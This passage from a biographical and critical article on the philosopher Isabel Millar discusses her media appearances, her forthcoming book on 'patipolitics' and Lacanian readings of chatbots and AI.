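The festival's publicity may also be the source of some praise in her later biographies. Berlin Science Week quotes an unnamed source calling her "One of the UK's leading young thinkers". HowTheLightGetsIn had introduced her at Hay as "one of the country's leading young thinkers". If so, the praise came from an organisation that was promoting a talk.

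Her podcast appearances are the best-documented part of her public work, because anyone can listen to them. In an episode of Reverb by Sane listed on Podchaser, she talked about how she came to philosophy and how a writer builds a thesis out of concepts. On 1Dime Radio she discussed ChatGPT and other language models, which her 2021 book came too early to cover. She also recorded a conversation with Mary Wild, who makes a podcast about film and psychoanalysis, and FUTURES Podcast mentions appearances on Schizotopia, Machinic Unconscious Happy Hour and Parallax Views. Many of these programmes had listeners who knew some critical theory. She also appeared on Singularity Radio, whose connection with Ray Kurzweil made it a less sympathetic setting and a better test of her argument.

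A quick reading of Millar's biographies can give an inflated impression of her television work. British Comedy Guide lists one appearance on BBC2's *Frankie Boyle's New World Order*, which came before the book, yet HowTheLightGetsIn was still calling her appearances on the show "recent" in 2023. The festival also listed BBC iPlayer separately, but iPlayer is the BBC's streaming service and may have carried the same programme. It named Netflix without a title and the Freud Museum without an event, and her biography is the only source for those two claims.

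According to another guest biography, from FUTURES Podcast, Millar's other work includes *Entrevista*, an interview programme on the Russian state channel Russia Today, and *Build Me Somebody to Love*, a documentary from Tomorrow Unlocked. The biography adds that BBC Drama used her as a psychoanalytic script consultant, but doesn't name a production.

She also gave an interview for a book by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot whose makers promote it as an artist. This was odd for someone so wary of the attention that humanlike robots get, although Ai-Da, which has a woman's face and name, resembles the artificial women in the films Millar had analysed.

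Berlin Science Week reports that Millar's "work" has appeared in Chinese, Turkish, Farsi, Spanish, Italian, French, Dutch, German and Arabic. Birkbeck refers more narrowly to translations of her "essays and interviews", which is probably more accurate. Neither names a translator, publisher or title, so the list of languages does not establish that *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence* has been translated into all nine.

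## Suffering, chatbots and work: the later writing, 2021 to 2026

Millar's main project since her first book has been a second, *Patipolitics*, which had not come out by 5 December 2026. The term was already a keyword of her 2020 thesis and part of a chapter title in her first book. According to FUTURES Podcast, she was writing a book about the idea by December 2021. She has since also spoken about chatbots and about AI and work, though the organisers of some of these talks published little more than a title.

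### Governing enjoyment

Patipolitics means the political government of enjoyment and suffering. The word is modelled on "biopolitics" and "necropolitics" and comes from the Latin *patior*, "to suffer", which also gave English "patient" and "passion".

Foucault's term "biopolitics" describes how modern states manage the life of their populations. Kings showed their power by putting people to death, but a modern state also counts births, drains swamps and vaccinates children, because it wants a healthy and productive population. Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian-born theorist who teaches in Johannesburg, thought this account neglected places where rulers exercise power mainly through death. His essay "Necropolitics", which appeared in English in 2003, discusses slave plantations, colonies and occupied territories, where rulers decide who may be killed and keep whole populations in conditions close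 to death. Millar told Below the Radar that she was thinking about Mbembe's idea when she came up with her own.

In describing the new book, her publisher adds "regimes of enjoyment" to life and death as a third way power works. Suppose, for example, that a fifteen-year-old girl spends her evenings comparing her face with filtered photographs. In terms of life, a health ministry might count her in its anxiety statistics. In terms of death, nobody is threatening her. Neither explains why she keeps looking when it hurts, or what the company showing her the photographs gains from it.

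Enjoyment, in Lacan's sense, is the same experience as suffering. A Lacanian would therefore doubt that the company could remove the girl's pain and leave her with a pleasant hobby, since the painful comparison is what holds her attention.

Millar also told Below the Radar that examples of patipolitics are everywhere, which makes it hard to see what the word excludes, but the publisher's description sets a limit. It lists the family, social media, religion and the culture industries as places where people enjoy the body, through things like self-image, taboos and codes of sexual morality, and says these become patipolitical when "apparatuses of power" harness them. Scratching an insect bite until it bleeds is enjoyment in Lacan's sense, but it isn't patipolitical by this definition because no apparatus of power harnesses it.

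Followers of Foucault could reply that he had already covered this ground. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he argued that sex mattered so much to modern states because it connected the individual body to the birth rate. But he also thought that institutions such as the clinic and the confessional had largely produced sexuality by getting people to talk about it. For Lacan, something in sexuality resists every institution, because no formula makes the two sexual positions fit. The American theorist Joan Copjec, also listed among Millar's thesis keywords, defended Lacan against Foucault along these lines in *Read My Desire* (1994). If Foucault was right, Millar's patipolitics is a branch of biopolitics and hardly needs a new term.

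There is also some overlap with necropolitics. Mbembe had already described a government of suffering when he wrote that a slave owner keeps the slave alive, because the slave's labour has a price, but in a state of injury. Millar adds the owner's enjoyment and, in her fictional cases, a victim who cannot die.

### Abuse and resetting

Millar's example for the concept is a sexbot that can be reset, like the hosts in *Westworld*. If a guest beats one in the evening, it remembers nothing by morning. Millar told Below the Radar that people already make others suffer for their own enjoyment, but still have a general idea that it is wrong. A resettable being weakens that idea because its owner can say there are "no repercussions".

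Resetting removes several ordinary reasons against cruelty. The host has no lasting injury, does not dread the next visit and cannot tell anyone what happened. The threat of death cannot control it either, so necropolitics fits the case badly. But resetting the host doesn't undo what was done to it. If a hospital operated without anaesthetic and then gave its patients a drug that erased the memory, most people would still say that the operation had hurt them. If the host can suffer, resetting gives it no protection, and may leave it worse off, because it can never learn to avoid the guest.

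If the host cannot suffer, any harm has to fall on the guest or on other people. Millar asked what would happen to people if the infrastructure that lets them enjoy, or make others suffer, became vastly more powerful. Kant had a similar worry that cruelty to animals made a person harder towards other people. Whether this happens with artificial victims is an empirical question. The closest large body of research is on violent video games, and psychologists still disagree about whether the games make players more aggressive. Millar did not predict an answer, and said the question belonged, for now, to a "fictive future".

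### The planned book

The Swiss bookseller Lehmanns gives the table of contents of *Patipolitics*, which Bloomsbury is to publish. The first of the five chapters is "Life-Death-Sex: A Genealogy of Suffering", and its title appears to follow the order of the three concepts. The second, "The Singularity of Sex: Infinite Intelligence Beyond the Horizon", refers to the singularity, when Kurzweil and others expect machine intelligence to exceed human understanding. "Impossible Objects: Techne and Woman" returns to two subjects of the first book, practical know-how and Lacan's claim that Woman doesn't exist.

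The fourth chapter is "Plug Me In, Turn Me On: Bodies in the Alethosphere". The alethosphere is Lacan's name for the surroundings that science has filled with signals and devices, and lathouses are the objects in it. In 1970, soon after the Apollo 13 accident, he told his seminar that the astronauts had never left the alethosphere, because a human voice had accompanied them throughout.

The last chapter is titled "Phallic Rockets and Keplerian Space: We Don't Yet Know What A Body Can Do". Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the sun at one focus and nothing at the other. Lacan thought this a greater upheaval than Copernicus's, because Copernicus had only put a new body at the centre. The rockets may be those of Musk's and Bezos's space companies. The subtitle adapts a remark by Spinoza that Deleuze liked to quote, so Millar is returning at least to a favourite line of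 the tradition she had turned away from.

According to the publisher's description, the book covers first the destructive side of patipolitics and then its "positive and generative dimensions". The latter would go beyond what Millar has said in interviews, where her examples are of abuse, but the description gives no example of a positive patipolitics. It may also be several years out of date, since the biography printed with it still places Millar at the University of Kent, which she had probably left by 2023.

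The publication date has moved repeatedly. The notes to Rendering Unconscious' *Dr Isabel Millar & Dwayne Monroe on Psychoanalysis & AI Doomerism* announced the book for 2023 with the subtitle *On the Government of Sexual Suffering*. Tomlinsons then listed it for 12 December 2024 as *The Philosophy of Sexual Suffering*, and the New Zealand supplier Library Supply gave 21 August 2025. Lehmanns gave 17 September 2026, but that date also passed. The latest date is 18 March 2027, from the American bookseller Books-A-Million, which lists a 240-page book at $90 in hardback and $29.95 in paperback. The bookseller Olibro also gives 2027. There is no explanation for the delays in any of the listings.

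### Chatbots and the big Other

Millar's fullest known discussion of language models is her November 2025 interview with 1Dime Radio. The programme's notes list the questions but not her answers. About twenty-five minutes of the recording cover whether AI can think or enjoy, and shorter parts cover consciousness, originality and love. About ten more minutes cover whether ChatGPT and similar models are becoming a "Big Other", or "an oracle of authority".

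People address the big Other even when nobody is listening. A woman who keeps a diary that nobody will ever read may still correct her spelling, as if someone would read it. Lacan thought that nobody really occupies the place of the big Other, and that judges, doctors and priests only speak in its name.

A chatbot is an unusual candidate for the big Other because it answers. A man who asks it whether to leave his wife gets a fluent reply that doesn't sound like any particular person, and he can easily take it for the opinion of people in general, or of reason itself. In fact, a company trained the model, decided what it should refuse and adjusted its tone. Remembering this may weaken the effect, although people obey judges even while knowing that they are only human.

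In December 2021, Millar told FUTURES Podcast that cognitive scientists had modelled the human mind on the computer and were now trying to model computers on the mind, which she called "reversing a metaphor back on itself". The criticism is useful against anyone who thinks a machine must remember as people do because engineers call part of it "memory". But a comparison can be accurate even if one of the things compared is man-made. The heart, for example, works as a pump, and surgeons have implanted mechanical hearts.

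In the same interview, she contrasted psychoanalysis with approaches that try to remove a symptom and fit the patient back into work and society. She attributed these aims to cognitive science, though her description better fits some kinds of cognitive therapy. An analyst, she said, treats the symptom as a clue and looks for the form of suffering particular to that person. Chapman reports that many people already use ChatGPT for "therapy" and "analysis". By Millar's standard, a chatbot that calms a user enough to return to work has not done psychoanalysis, even if the user is satisfied.

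### Natality and proletarianization

In the published abstract of her Birkbeck talk "Pluribus: Natality and AI", Millar discusses *Pluribus*, a television drama in which almost everyone on earth joins a single, contented mind, while a handful of immune people stay outside it. She compares this with the promise of a superior intelligence that will solve every problem and satisfy every desire. In her view the promise only looks new, because it keeps absorbing whatever is exceptional back into an algorithm. She suggests that the German philosopher Theodor Adorno might have called this "pseudo-activity", his term for busyness that changes nothing.

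She contrasts it with natality, Hannah Arendt's idea that each birth brings into the world someone who can begin something unprecedented. She ends the abstract by saying that the intelligence supposed to replace people lacks the "intractable singularity of subjectivity". This returns to the question she had found in *Blade Runner 2049*, whether it matters that someone was born and not made.

An obvious objection is that machines do produce new things. If a program proves a previously unproved theorem, the proof is new in any ordinary sense. Arendt's idea can survive this, because natality concerns who begins something, not how original the result is. But then the argument depends on showing that the program is not a "who". The abstract asserts this without giving a reason, as abstracts often do.

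Berlin Science Week gives only a title and a biography for her talk "Capacity Reversal Syndrome: On AI and Proletarianization". In Marx, proletarianization is the process by which people who owned their tools come to depend on selling their labour. Stiegler, whose account of technology Millar used in her first book, extended the word to any loss of knowledge to machines, as when a driver who always follows satellite navigation can no longer find the way without it. The title doesn't show which sense Millar meant, or what the "syndrome" is.

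### Safety and regulation

Millar has said a lot about who holds power over AI but very little about how to make it safe. She told FUTURES Podcast that so much money and influence in so few hands "can't be without danger", and that critics should keep pointing out exploitation and prejudice. She also wants people from the humanities to help decide what AI is for. Her view of the technology is mixed, and she told Singularity Radio that it exposes "all the amazing things about us" along with the terrible ones.

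Millar is not known to have proposed a method of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), supported a particular law, or estimated the risk of a catastrophe. The notes to the 1Dime Radio interview list safety as a topic, but none of the timed sections is about it. Her Rendering Unconscious episode with Dwayne Monroe, a critic of the technology industry, was about "AI doomerism", a dismissive name for the fear that AI will destroy or overpower humanity. The title doesn't show whether she dismisses that fear herself.

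Her theory raises a difficulty for alignment, though she is not known to have drawn this conclusion herself. If desire comes from a missing object that nothing can supply, people's requests are a poor guide to what would satisfy them. An obedient machine would keep bringing new coats to the man who always wants another. This is a reason to doubt that obedience is enough, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what the machine should do instead.

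### Other Lacanians on chatbots

Black and Johanssen start from the relation between chatbot and user. They argue that ChatGPT is "inherently relational", since its developers and users shape it, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an independent, quasi-human agent. They analyse this relation using Lacan's concept of the big Other, his five "discourses" (diagrams of who addresses whom, and from what position) and the relation between analyst and patient.

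Black and Johanssen direct their objection at two other studies, by Magee and colleagues and by Heimann and Hübener, and not at Millar. Magee and colleagues had treated language models as "automated subjects", a deliberate fiction they thought would help explain the models' biases.

Black and Johanssen's objection can still be applied to Millar's question, "does it enjoy?", although neither she nor they are known to have done so. The word "it" refers to the chatbot as a single thing that might enjoy, which is close to the assumption that Black and Johanssen reject. A companion app might keep a lonely user talking until three in the morning. The user gets comfort and loses sleep, and the company gets another month's subscription. Asking whether the app enjoys this leaves out both the user and the company. It would be better to ask, "Who enjoys by means of it, and who suffers?", which is very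 nearly the question of patipolitics. Millar's later concept therefore withstands the objection better than her best-known question does. So does her Birkbeck abstract, in which she denies that this kind of AI has a subject's singularity.

The relational argument can't by itself show that a chatbot isn't a subject. Developers and users shape the chatbot, but Lacan thought that human subjects also take shape through other people's speech. Black and Johanssen therefore need their further claims about what forms a human subject.

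Alenka Zupančič, who had endorsed Millar's first book, gives language models a larger share of what psychoanalysis studies. According to *Disavowal, Science and Subjectivity*, Birkbeck's announcement of a conversation with her, she proposes that they work as an externalised unconscious without a subject. This is easiest to understand through the early Lacan's idea of the unconscious as combining symbols. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing contains patterns of that sort, which no single writer knew or intended, but it has no subject for whom they are a problem. The host who says "how nice that you're leaving" blushes and has to wonder what he meant, while a chatbot that produces the same sentence does neither. A sceptic might answer that these patterns are only an archive, because an unconscious has to trouble someone.

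In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, Slavoj Žižek also argues that the machine is not a subject, but says users experience it as a "maternal superego" that tells them to enjoy. The superego is the part of the mind that Freud held responsible for guilt, and Lacan thought it commands enjoyment as well as forbidding it. A user may feel this command when a chatbot finishes one task and immediately offers three more, and may then feel vaguely guilty about closing the window.
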